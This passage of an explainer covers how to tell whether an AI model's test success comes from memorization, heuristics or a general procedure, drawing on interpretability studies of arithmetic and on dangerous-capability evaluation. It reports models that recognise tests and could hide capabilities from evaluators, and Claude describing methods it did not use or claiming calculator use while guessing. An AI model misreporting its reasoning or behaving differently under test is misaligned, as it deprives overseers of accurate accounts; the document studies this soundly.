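# Memorization, Heuristics or a General Procedure: Judging What Lies Behind an AI Model's Capability

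## Three ways to pass a test, and why a score cannot tell them apart

A large language model is a program that produces text. Its developers don't write the rules it follows, but adjust billions of numbers, called parameters, until it predicts a very large collection of writing well. Any ability the model has in arithmetic, chess or computer security comes from that process, and nobody can identify it simply by looking at the parameters. People therefore find out what a model can do mainly by giving it a set of questions, often a published benchmark, and counting the right answers. But a model can arrive at a right answer in several ways, and methods that give the same answers to every question in the test may give different answers to the next one.

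*Lookup* is retrieving a stored answer for a particular input, with no computation that would work for other inputs. Reciting that seven eights are fifty-six is lookup. A *heuristic* is a rule that gives the right answer for many inputs of a kind, but not all. Adding -s to form an English plural is a heuristic, since it turns "child" into "childs". A *general procedure* is a computation that gives the right answer for every input of a stated kind, apart from slips in carrying it out. Long multiplication is a general procedure for whole numbers, and a tired person who occasionally gets a digit wrong is still following it.

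A single answer can combine these methods. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind uses plurals as an example of memorisation combined with rules of thumb. Adding -s works for most nouns, and the speaker memorises the exceptions. Similarly, a child adding 47 and 38 in columns recalls that 7 + 8 = 15 and follows a procedure to carry the 1. So the useful question about a model is usually which method produced each part of an answer, and which part would fail first on unfamiliar input.

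A small experiment shows how little the score helps with that question. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained four transformers (the network design behind current language models) to add and subtract one-digit numbers, leaving out the four problems that combine 5 and 7. All four models learned to answer the training problems without error. On the full set of problems, including the four left out, the smallest model scored 100% and the other three scored 98%. On the four left-out problems alone, the smallest model, with about 1,460 parameters, was right in all 40 attempts. The other three, the largest of which had over 10 million parameters, were right in none.

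The larger models behaved like a lookup table. The smallest had learned more than a table, but when Barron and White tried it on numbers up to 19, it got no additions right and under 5% of the subtractions. Its answers on one-digit numbers match those of a general procedure, but it clearly doesn't have a general procedure for arithmetic as people ordinarily mean it. The evidence (four missing problems, all built from the same two digits, in tiny models) is too thin to conclude that large models memorise more in general, but it does show that different mechanisms can produce nearly equal scores.

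### What a table would cost

Sometimes we can rule out a lookup table because it would be too large to store. A complete table for adding two whole numbers from 0 to 999 needs a million entries, one for each possible pair. For two ten-digit numbers, it needs about 10²⁰. Column addition needs only 200 one-digit cases, because there are 100 pairs of digits, each with or without a carry coming in. With an instruction to move one column to the left and repeat, those 200 cases are enough to add numbers of any length.

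In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque imagined two books that would let someone who cannot add sum twenty ten-digit numbers. One lists the answer to every possible problem and has 10²⁰⁰ entries, far more than the universe has atoms. The other has a ten-by-ten table of digits and four short procedures, and would fit in a pamphlet. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, turns this contrast into a criterion. A table's description grows with the number of answers it gives, while an algorithm's stays fixed. This criterion is strict enough to exclude an electronic adder built for numbers of one width, because wider numbers need more circuitry, even though the adder is a general procedure within that width.

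Applying any of this to a language model requires knowing how much the model can store. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn and can only be memorized. They measured how many fewer bits it takes to encode the strings with the trained model than without it. The saving stops growing when the model is full, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports 2 bits per parameter for factual knowledge, so a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for small transformers trained on random labels. These estimates differ by more than a factor of four, so measured capacity evidently depends on the setting.

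A sum of two numbers below 1,000 has 1,999 possible values, so each entry takes about 11 bits. Entries for longer numbers take more bits.

| Problem | Entries | Bits for the answers | Parameters at 3.6 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers from 0 to 999 | 10⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁷ | 3 million |
| Two five-digit numbers | 10¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10¹¹ | 49 billion |
| Two six-digit numbers | 10¹² | 2.1 × 10¹³ | 5.8 trillion |
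| Two ten-digit numbers | 10²⁰ | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 9.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Column addition, any length | 200 | under 900 | 240, plus the instructions |

A model's size cannot rule out that it memorized every three-digit sum, since a model of 7 billion parameters could hold the whole table more than a thousand times over, even at 2 bits per parameter. Size does rule this out for ten-digit sums. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) relates knowledge to size in 93 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). The largest has 1,600 billion parameters, and the table would need about 600 million times its estimated capacity. Morris and colleagues measured capacity on models of at most about 7 million parameters, so applying their figure to models with trillions is a leap. But a parameter that occupies 16 bits cannot hold more than 16 bits, and even at that impossible rate the model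 would be too small by a factor of over 100 million. For six-digit sums the gap is smaller, and whether the table fits does depend on the capacity estimate.

The amount of training data is another limit. Morris and colleagues mention a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the word-pieces that such models read. There are more than six million different ten-digit addition problems for each of those tokens.

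A network could halve the table by using the fact that a + b equals b + a. But any such compression relies on a regularity among the sums, and to that extent the network is no longer just looking up answers. Li finds some evidence of the same difference in real models. Newer models have more reasoning ability per parameter than older ones, but across 100 open-weight models, recall of obscure facts has not measurably improved with release date once size is held constant.

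The size argument has one large gap, because it concerns the whole range of possible questions and a test is only a sample from that range. To pass a published test of 1,000 ten-digit sums, a model needs to store only 1,000 answers, which any model can do. Stored answers are useless if the examiner draws new problems at random after training has ended. Levesque calculates that a machine with 10²⁰ of the 10²⁰⁰ answers would have essentially no chance of meeting a problem it had stored. That calculation does not apply to problems that have been on the internet for three years, since the model may have seen them in training.

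### Why heuristics escape the size argument

Heuristics take up little storage, so calculating how much a model can store cannot rule them out. For example, an invented rule close to real addition adds the two digits in each column, plus one if the digits in the column immediately to the right sum to ten or more. This rule handles ordinary carries but fails when a column whose digits sum to nine receives a carry, because it does not pass the carry on to the next column. For 457 + 345, it gives 702 instead of 802.

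The rule needs no more storage than column addition, and it is right for 91% of all pairs from 0 to 999. A test of twenty random problems would miss the fault about 15% of the time, and a test that avoided long carries would always miss it. On ten-digit numbers the rule is right 65% of the time. This is a toy case, and language models actually add in a stranger way, but it shows that a compact mechanism can score highly and still fail on one particular kind of problem.

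### Block's machine

The argument that good behaviour does not show which mechanism produced it is older than language models. Its best-known version is a thought experiment about the Turing Test by the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to work out which is which. Block supposes that the test lasts an hour, so only finitely many conversations can fit into it. A large and well-funded team could in principle list every one in which the second party's remarks are sensible. The machine takes the judge's opening sentence, finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. It responds to each later message in the same way, searching for conversations that match everything so far.

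Such a machine would pass, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". All the cleverness in its replies comes from the people who wrote the list. Block was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly, but his argument also applies to narrower abilities and to any finite test. A table can hold the answers that a competent procedure would give to any finite set of questions, so a perfect score does not prove that such a procedure produced the answers.

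The obvious objection is that the machine could not exist. Block considers this, estimating the number of conversations at 10¹⁵⁰⁰, and answers that any logically possible counterexample refutes a claim about the concept of intelligence, even if it could never be built. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation the machine could physically sustain. A longer conversation needs a bigger store, which takes longer to consult because no signal can travel faster than light. Even with one bit in every Planck volume, a cube some 10⁻³⁵ metres on a side, the machine could keep going for only about 27 seconds. A store one mile in radius, at an optimistic density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, would last under six seconds. Levesque, responding to Block, complains that "sufficiently large" soon comes to mean impossibly large.

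Block's argument still holds as a point about the concept. But the reply from size is a good one for someone deciding whether to rely on an actual model, because that person can ignore machines bigger than planets, and pure lookup is not feasible for open-ended conversation or fresh ten-digit sums. The reply is much weaker against a smaller machine that Block also describes, which would combine a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program. That program imitated a psychiatrist in some two hundred lines of code. It searched the user's sentence for key words and returned a stock reply, so any mention of a father drew a question about the father. Some users confided in it. Block concedes that tricks only postpone the explosion in size, but a test is finite, so postponing it may be enough to pass. The serious rival to a general procedure is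 therefore a combination of stored items and heuristics, and a model's size is no reason to dismiss it.

Even a test on material withheld from training may rule out memorization without showing whether a model uses heuristics or a general procedure. *Representation in large language models (2025)* discusses a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello with a quarter of the game's possible continuations missing. On ordinary games it still chose a legal move 99.98% of the time, against 99.99% for a network trained without the gap. It could not have done this by looking up memorized games, but it could have used a good enough collection of rules of thumb about legal moves. The paper itself cautions that success on unfamiliar inputs does not always reveal what produced it.

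### Looking inside

If a model's behaviour doesn't settle the question, researchers can examine the network. A neural network is a stack of *layers*, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers for later layers. A *neuron* is a unit in a layer that computes one of those numbers. A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components that accounts for its behaviour on one task. To find circuits, researchers rely heavily on *ablation*, which means disabling part of the network to see what changes in the output.

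The Google DeepMind team tried this on factual recall. Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, can name the sports of 1,500 athletes. The team used ablation to narrow the source of this ability down to five layers with about 50,000 neurons. The team could not explain how those neurons produce the answers, and came to think that the usual sort of explanation does not exist for pure lookup.

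Explaining a circuit means describing its intermediate results in terms that apply to many inputs, such as "this column produces a carry" or "there is a vertical edge on the left of the image". In a pure memory task, nothing that inputs have in common helps determine the answer. Knowing LeBron James's team, for example, doesn't help with Donovan Mitchell's. The intermediate results can therefore only be arbitrary combinations of individual items, and the only complete account of what the circuit does is the list of inputs and outputs. Any shorter account would be a rule that produces the answers, and a task with such a rule is not a pure memory task.

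This seems right, with some qualifications that the team mostly makes itself. Athletes' names carry hints about their sport, so the example is not quite pure lookup. Other kinds of explanation remain possible, such as tracing an answer back to the training text that produced it. And a neuron's behaviour on any finite set of inputs can be written out as a table, even in a network that generalises well, so such a table is not evidence of lookup. A short description that correctly predicts a circuit's output on new inputs is strong evidence against lookup. Failure to find one is weaker evidence for lookup, because the researchers may not have found it yet.

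### How each mechanism should fail

Each mechanism suggests a different pattern of failure. These are hypotheses, and real models may not oblige.

Lookup should fail on any item that isn't stored, and how hard a person would find the item should hardly matter. *Representation in large language models* points out that a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't include the answer to 13 × 12. Barron and White's larger models failed on 5 + 7, which is no harder than 5 + 6. Some researchers suspect that language models use a looser kind of retrieval that accepts near matches. If they do, changing a number in a familiar question should produce a telltale error, in which the model gives the answer to the original question.

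Heuristics should fail on inputs they do not cover, or where they conflict with one another. Weizenbaum had to rank the key words in his program because a sentence about a father who fears everybody triggers two replies at once. Such failures should cluster on recognisable kinds of input and recur whenever those kinds appear. They may be very rare on inputs that resemble the training data (*in-distribution* inputs) and common on inputs that differ from it in some particular way (*out-of-distribution* inputs). A deliberate search should be much better at finding them than random sampling.

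A model that follows a general procedure should fail more often as the number of steps grows. If it gets each column of a sum right 96% of the time, independently of the others, it will get a three-column sum right 88% of the time and a ten-column sum 66%. Longer problems should also be harder because one pass through a network has a fixed number of layers, whereas many problems need more steps as they get larger, a point that *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) stresses. The model can get round this by writing out intermediate results and reading them back, but then it needs room to write and has to keep track of which step it is on.

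Those two percentages are close to the faulty carrying rule's 91% and 65%, so accuracy that declines with length does not by itself show that a model uses a general procedure. Which sums go wrong can help distinguish the faulty rule from a general procedure with random slips. The faulty rule misses the same sums on every attempt, all of them with a carry into a nine, and would get a twenty-digit sum right if it had no such column. Random slips can occur in any sum, and a second attempt often corrects them.

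### When the test is for danger

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model could substantially help someone cause serious harm, such as by attacking computer networks or making a biological weapon. Developers use the results to decide on release and safeguards. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), recommends measuring what a model adds to the means a particular actor already has. A model that helps a novice a good deal may add very little for a state laboratory.

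It is easier to show that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. A single success can show that the model has it, if evaluators can rule out luck and a stored answer. A claim that the model lacks it has to hold for every prompt, tool, time limit and user that the evaluators did not try, and CSIS notes that performance varies substantially with all of these. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It adds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so evaluators could miss a dangerous capability.

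A test score can overstate or understate a model's danger, depending on how the model produced its answers. A model that passes a hacking test by reciting a published solution may be no use against a system nobody has written about, in which case its score overstates the danger. (Where the information itself is dangerous, as in parts of biology, recital may be all the help a malicious user needs.) A failure can be just as misleading if the model relied on a heuristic that didn't cover the test question. A user who rephrases the request or breaks it into familiar pieces may then get the help that evaluators reported the model couldn't give.

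## Addition inside language models

Addition is convenient for studying these mechanisms because nobody disputes the right answers and most people know a general procedure for finding them. A model's size doesn't show whether it calculates the sums of three-digit numbers or recalls them from memory, so researchers have had to examine the networks' internal workings.

### Finding the parts that matter

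Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, gave one of the first detailed accounts of how language models do arithmetic. They studied four open models, none specially trained in arithmetic: Meta's Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B, and GPT-J (6 billion parameters). Each question had the form "226 − 68 =". The researchers used only numbers that the model reads and writes as single tokens, which for the Llama models means numbers up to about 1,000. The model therefore could not work digit by digit and had to produce the whole answer as its next token, in one pass through the network.

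Each layer of a transformer has two parts. *Attention heads* copy information from one position in the text to another, and a *multi-layer perceptron*, or MLP, then processes the information at each position. The neurons relevant here are in the MLPs. To find out which components the answer depends on, Nikankin and colleagues used *activation patching*, which involves running the model on one question while replacing one component's output with its output from another question. For example, they might run "21 + 17 =", whose answer is 38, and record every component's output, then run "226 − 68 =" with one of the recorded outputs swapped in. If the swap makes 158 less likely or 38 more likely, the answer depends on that component.

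Let p and q be the probability of the answer 158 before and after the swap, and let p′ and q′ be the same for 38. The size of the effect is then

effect = ½ × [(p − q)/q + (q′ − p′)/p′]

Suppose a swap cuts the probability of 158 from 0.9 to 0.3 and raises that of 38 from 0.001 to 0.002. The effect is ½ × (2 + 1) = 1.5. A component that isn't involved in the calculation has an effect of about zero.

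Very few attention heads mattered. In Llama3-8B, three heads serve all four operations, each copying one part of the problem (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the final position, the equals sign. The MLPs in the second half of the network then produce the answer at that position. A simple classifier can reliably read the answer from the network's internal state there only from layer 16 onwards.

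The researchers then tested whether these components are enough by themselves. They replaced the output of every other component with its average over all the arithmetic questions, which removes any information about the particular question. A model gives each possible next token a score, known as a *logit*, and the token with the highest score is its likeliest answer. Nikankin and colleagues divided the right answer's score by the highest score, and from this they calculated *faithfulness*, the share of the full model's performance that the circuit reproduces alone:

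faithfulness = (C − N) / (M − N)

Here C is the measure with only the circuit working, M the measure for the full model, and N the measure with every component averaged out. The circuit scored 0.96 on average across the four operations, which doesn't mean it got 96% of the answers right. M is always 1 because the researchers used only questions that the full model answers correctly. A C below 1 therefore means that another token ranked above the right answer on some questions.

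Most of the neurons in the later MLPs are unnecessary too. About 200 per layer, or 1.5%, are enough for high faithfulness.

### How 226 − 68 becomes 158

A neuron in an MLP fires (takes a high value) when its input matches some pattern, and then raises the scores of certain tokens or passes information to later layers. Nikankin and colleagues plotted when each important neuron fires, for every pair of numbers up to 300, and many of the plots showed patterns that a person can name. Neuron 12,439 in layer 24 of Llama3-8B, for instance, fires on subtractions whose answers lie between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a remainder, such as answers divisible by 8, or to a digit in a particular place. Some respond to only one of the two numbers in the question.

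Several neurons of this kind can together pick out 158, though none can do so alone. The table below shows four rules of the kinds the researchers found, each adding one point to every number that fits it. Only the first rule corresponds to a neuron they describe for this question, and real neurons add unequal amounts.

| Candidate answer | Between 150 and 180 | Even | Ends in 8 | 5 in the tens place | Total |
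|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | | 1 | 1 | | 2 |
| 157 | 1 | | | 1 | 2 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 1 | | 3 |

Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics". To measure how much of the circuit this description covers, they wrote a program that compares the questions on which a neuron fires most strongly with the questions that a given heuristic covers. If the two sets overlap by at least 60%, the neuron counts as implementing the heuristic. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation implement at least one heuristic. The figure depends on a long list of ranges, remainders and digit patterns that the researchers drew up, so some of the matches may be loose. Disabling the neurons is a better test of whether these matches are meaningful.

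They did this in two ways. First, they disabled all the neurons of one heuristic at a time, such as those that respond to an even first number. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on questions that fit the heuristic, and by less on other questions. The model still answered most questions correctly because other heuristics supported the right answer and because some neurons fail to fire on questions that fit their heuristic.

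In the second experiment, the researchers took one question at a time, used its numbers to work out which heuristics should apply, and disabled neurons belonging to those heuristics. Accuracy fell much further than when they disabled the same number of neurons belonging to heuristics that did not apply. This is good evidence for the account, because the researchers could predict from the labels alone which neurons the model would need to answer a particular question.

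Llama3-8B gets 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions right for numbers up to 300, but only 84% of multiplications. Its errors don't seem to come from having too few heuristics for a question. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 questions that it answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong, and found that the wrong ones had more matching neurons on average. But those neurons gave the right answer less total support, because they fired too weakly or raised the right number's score too little. The difference was slight, so it probably isn't the whole explanation. The faulty carrying rule fails in a different way, because the rule itself is wrong for the sum.

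### Numbers on a dial

A label such as "fires when the answer ends in 8" describes a neuron's behaviour but does not explain how the network computes that final digit.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They began with how the models represent a single number, which can be pictured as a position on a dial. On a dial with ten marks, the pointer for 36 is at 6. Adding 59 moves it nine marks further, to 5, the last digit of the sum. On a dial with a hundred marks, the same addition moves the pointer from 36 to 95.

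Kantamneni and Tegmark found four such dials in the models, with 2, 5, 10 and 100 marks, and a straight line along which larger numbers lie further out. They call the whole arrangement a helix because combining a circle with a line makes one. They describe a model's internal state for a number a as a fixed linear combination of nine quantities: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

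A curve can fit a network's internal state without the network using it. To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran the model on a sum with one number changed, then patched in either the real internal state for the original number or the helix, which approximates that state with nine quantities. The real state raised the score of the original answer by 8.34 and the helix raised it by 7.21, while a polynomial with as many terms raised it by only 3.09. When the researchers shuffled the numbers before fitting the helix, patching it in had no useful effect, so the helix's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

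In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the dials for the two numbers to the final position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into dials for the sum, and later MLPs turn those into scores for particular answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the central step, the calculation that combines the dials, but they suspect that the network uses trigonometric identities for it. Their evidence is also weaker for Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, and they think this model likely uses a modified or additional method.

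About 1% of GPT-J's neurons (4,587) are enough to answer 80% of the questions, but that is still far more than a lookup table would need. Each of these neurons has 4,096 incoming and 4,096 outgoing weights. At Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, together they could store all 10,000 sums more than a thousand times over. The evidence against lookup is that the neurons' activity rises and falls regularly as the numbers increase. There would be no reason to expect this pattern if they stored a list of unrelated answers.

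The dials also help explain GPT-J's mistakes. It gets 19.5% of these sums wrong, and its wrong numbers are 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time. Answers that are 10 too low are no more common when the last digits require a carry, which is evidence against forgotten carries as the cause. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the errors to the final stage, in which the model turns the dials into an answer. Numbers ten apart look the same on the dials with 2, 5 and 10 marks, so only the hundred-mark dial and the line can separate them. In the table above, the closest rival to 158 was also ten away, at 168.

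Dials are more complicated than positions along a line, but they distinguish neighbouring numbers more reliably. A small error in position is enough to confuse 94 with 95, whereas the two numbers point in opposite directions on the two-mark dial. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested addition along the best straight line they could find in GPT-J's representation of numbers. The line fitted very well (R² = 0.997), yet for sums below 100, adding along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, against more than 80% for GPT-J.

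### Two paths to 95, and a textbook explanation

In the same year, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They used a method described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues). It trains a second, more interpretable network to imitate the model's MLPs. The units of this network, called *features*, respond to things a person can usually name. An *attribution graph* then shows which features contributed to which others in producing a particular answer.

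For 36 + 59, the graph shows two parallel paths. Features on the first respond to approximate size, and a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 leads to one for a sum near 92. Features on the second track last digits exactly, and a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leads to one for a sum ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5. If the estimate were off by more than five, this combination would give an answer wrong by ten, like most of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers.

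The last-digit path relies on what Lindsey and colleagues call lookup-table features, which hold the one-digit addition table that children also learn by heart. The model looks up these sums in many kinds of text, including some with no plus sign. The feature for 6 and 9 is active on a list of astronomical observations, where a measurement that starts in minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes should end in minute 45. It is also active on citations of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume 36 appeared in 1995, the sum of 1959 and 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

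This method gives a partial view. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. The second network also imitates the first imperfectly, so the *Polymer* experiment, which changed the real model's output as the account predicts, is stronger evidence than the graph alone.

They then asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before, with a rough estimate and a last digit. The model had described the method taught in schools, which is what explanations of addition in its training data describe. Learning to predict such explanations is different from learning to get sums right, so the method a model describes need not be the one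 it uses. A model's account of its method is therefore poor evidence of how it reached an answer, even when the answer is right and the described method would produce it.

### A small network with a general procedure

None of these studies recovered a complete procedure from a language model. Researchers have recovered one from much smaller networks, which shows what full success would look like. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and subtracting 113 if the result is 113 or more. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions.

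The model soon answered all the training questions correctly but failed on the rest, as a lookup table would. Thousands of training rounds later, its accuracy on the unseen questions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the final network gets its answers. It places each number a on several circles, at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that differs from circle to circle. It then combines the two numbers with the identity

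cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and the matching one for the sine. Each possible answer c receives a score that adds up cos(w(a + b − c)) over the circles, with a weight for each. If c is right, every cosine equals 1. Since 113 is prime, any wrong c makes every cosine smaller than 1, and the right answer comes out on top. The network used five circles.

Experiments support this description. When the researchers replaced the network's final scores with ones calculated from the formula, its error on unseen questions fell to about a fifth of what it had been. Disabling any of the five circles seriously harmed performance, and removing everything except the five improved it. A few lines of trigonometry reproduce the network's answers to all 12,769 questions, so it is fair to say that the network uses a general procedure.

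They also followed the change from lookup to procedure during training. For the first 1,400 rounds the network memorized. From then until about round 9,400 it built up the circles, while its accuracy on unseen questions hardly moved. It then dropped the memorized answers, and test accuracy rose sharply. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, drove the change, because the circles need smaller parameters than the stored answers do. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the network never generalized. For a while, a test on unseen questions would have missed a procedure that was already largely in place.

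Nikankin and colleagues found no such change of method in Pythia-6.9B. Its arithmetic depended on heuristic neurons in every saved copy they examined, from step 23,000 of training to step 143,000. They did not examine earlier copies, which were still poor at arithmetic.

Even tiny networks don't always learn the same procedure. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds that how a model splits numbers into tokens also matters. When a sum spans several tokens, networks trained on addition from scratch learn circular representations, because each token of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000. When the sum fits in one token, several strategies work, and which representation appears depends on the optimizer, the program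 that adjusts the parameters.

### One mechanism or several

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models use no single coherent algorithm for arithmetic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that they do use one for addition. Both studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They also largely agree on which parts of the models are involved: a few attention heads bring the numbers together, and one or two per cent of the neurons in the later layers do the rest of the computation. Many of the heuristics look like readings from a dial. For example, a neuron that fires when a number leaves remainder 2 on division by 5 responds to one position on a dial with five marks.

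*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the two accounts describe the same thing. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. It does not move six places around a circle of months, even though earlier work had shown that language models represent the months in a circle. When the researchers patched the internal state from the August question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. It sometimes answered 114, as one would expect if its largest dial had a hundred marks and so could not distinguish 14 from 114.

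Feucht and colleagues traced the sum to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Disabling them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the layer's other neurons cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups whose responses repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, and each group writes to the dial with the same period. On its own, a neuron from the two-mark group resembles one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics, because it responds to whether the sum is odd or even. But the contributions of a whole group add up to an arrow that points to the right mark on its dial. Disabling only the two odd-and-even neurons made the model's answers blur into neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity.

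A large part of the disagreement is about the level of description. Individual neurons are heuristics, but they are more organised than the word "bag" suggests, because groups of them carry out a calculation that works throughout the model's range. Nikankin and colleagues traced errors to weak support for the right answer rather than missing rules, and when GPT-J is wrong, it is usually off by exactly ten. Both findings are what one would expect from a sound calculation whose result is read out unreliably.

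This reconciliation is incomplete. It depends heavily on one layer of one model, and the 28 neurons do worst when both numbers are large. Feucht and colleagues could steer the model's answers through the dials only by amplifying the signal tenfold, which suggests that other parts of the network also contribute. Most of the evidence about dials concerns addition, while Nikankin and colleagues covered four operations. According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic is still an open problem.

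Whether to call the mechanism a general procedure depends on the range of numbers. For numbers up to 99, turning dials is a general procedure with occasional misreadings. Unlike column addition, it has no evident way to handle numbers too long for a single token, so it resembles the electronic adder that works only up to a fixed width.

### The same sum in symbols, words and code

If a model has one mechanism for addition, it should use that mechanism however the question is presented. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this by giving three Llama-3 models the same problems as symbols, short stories and Python code. Accuracy varied widely by format. Llama-3-8B got 75% of multiplications right in symbols, 65% in stories and 97% in code. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model, got 21%, 48% and 73%.

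The models nevertheless relied on a common core of neurons in all three formats. Naganna and colleagues took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the activity of about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of failed additions and subtractions in Llama-3-8B, and 80–85% of failed multiplications. Using the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. The researchers conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, and that separate circuits for each format aren't needed to explain them.

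That may be right, but the repair is weaker evidence than it looks. The successful run already contains the answer by the later layers, so copying its neurons may just transfer that answer. The experiment shows that the shared neurons can deliver a right answer in either format, but not why the other run failed. Someone testing a model may therefore learn little from a failure in symbols about how it would handle the same problem in code.

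Feucht and colleagues found something similar with months. Llama-3.1-8B got some questions wrong, such as which month comes twenty months after October, but patching showed that it had often computed the right sum (here, 10 + 20 = 30) and then failed to convert it to the right month (June). A test that scores only the final answer would count these errors as failures to add.

These 2026 studies use Llama 3 models, which date from 2024, so applying their findings to the strongest current models is an extrapolation. Tokenization is one reason for using the older models. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) restricts its arithmetic experiments to a Llama model because GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B split most two- and three-digit numbers into several tokens, which makes the circuit harder to isolate.

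### Written working and calculators

In all these experiments, the model answers at once. Writing out its working first changes the problem. For example, 123,456 + 876,544 is 1,000,000. To get the first digit right without any working, the model has to account for a carry that starts in the ones column. If it adds from the right and writes down each carry, every step is a small sum of the kind it already does well.

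A model that adds in a single step should fail on long numbers and long chains of carries. If it writes out its working, independent errors accumulate across the steps instead. Llama3-8B adds numbers up to 300 correctly 97% of the time. At that rate for each three-digit step, a model would get a sum of twenty-digit numbers, which takes seven steps, right 81% of the time, or more often if it checks its work. The months question should also become easier, since the model can write down 30 and then subtract 24.

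This works only if the answer depends on the written steps, and sometimes it doesn't. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the research, describes a maths example in which Claude produces the final number first and then the steps that lead to it. One way to check is to change a written step and see whether the answer changes.

A model's own ability to add hardly matters when it has a calculator, because it only has to choose the right operation and copy the numbers correctly. Its mistakes should come from those steps. A model that adds poorly on its own may then do arithmetic almost perfectly, so a test without a calculator can greatly underestimate what someone could do with the model and a calculator. But an evaluator needs to see the calculator's log. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a case from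 the Anthropic research in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it was using a calculator, while the attribution graph showed that it had guessed the answer incorrectly.

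## Parentheses: equal scores, different rules

Studies of addition start from a model's answers and look for the mechanism behind them. An evaluator would like to do the reverse and use a model's internals to predict how it will handle inputs unlike those in the test. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried this on a very simple task. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses, and chose the training data so that two different rules would each earn a perfect score.

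Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first j symbols of a string, and let n be its length. The *counting rule* accepts a string that has equal numbers of both:

o(n) = c(n)

The *nesting rule* also requires every closing parenthesis to have an earlier opening one to match it, so closings can never be ahead:

o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n

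The balance, o(j) − c(j), makes both rules easy to check. The counting rule requires only that the final balance be zero. The nesting rule also requires that the balance never go negative.

| String | Balance after each symbol | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Kind used in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0 | accept | accept | yes |
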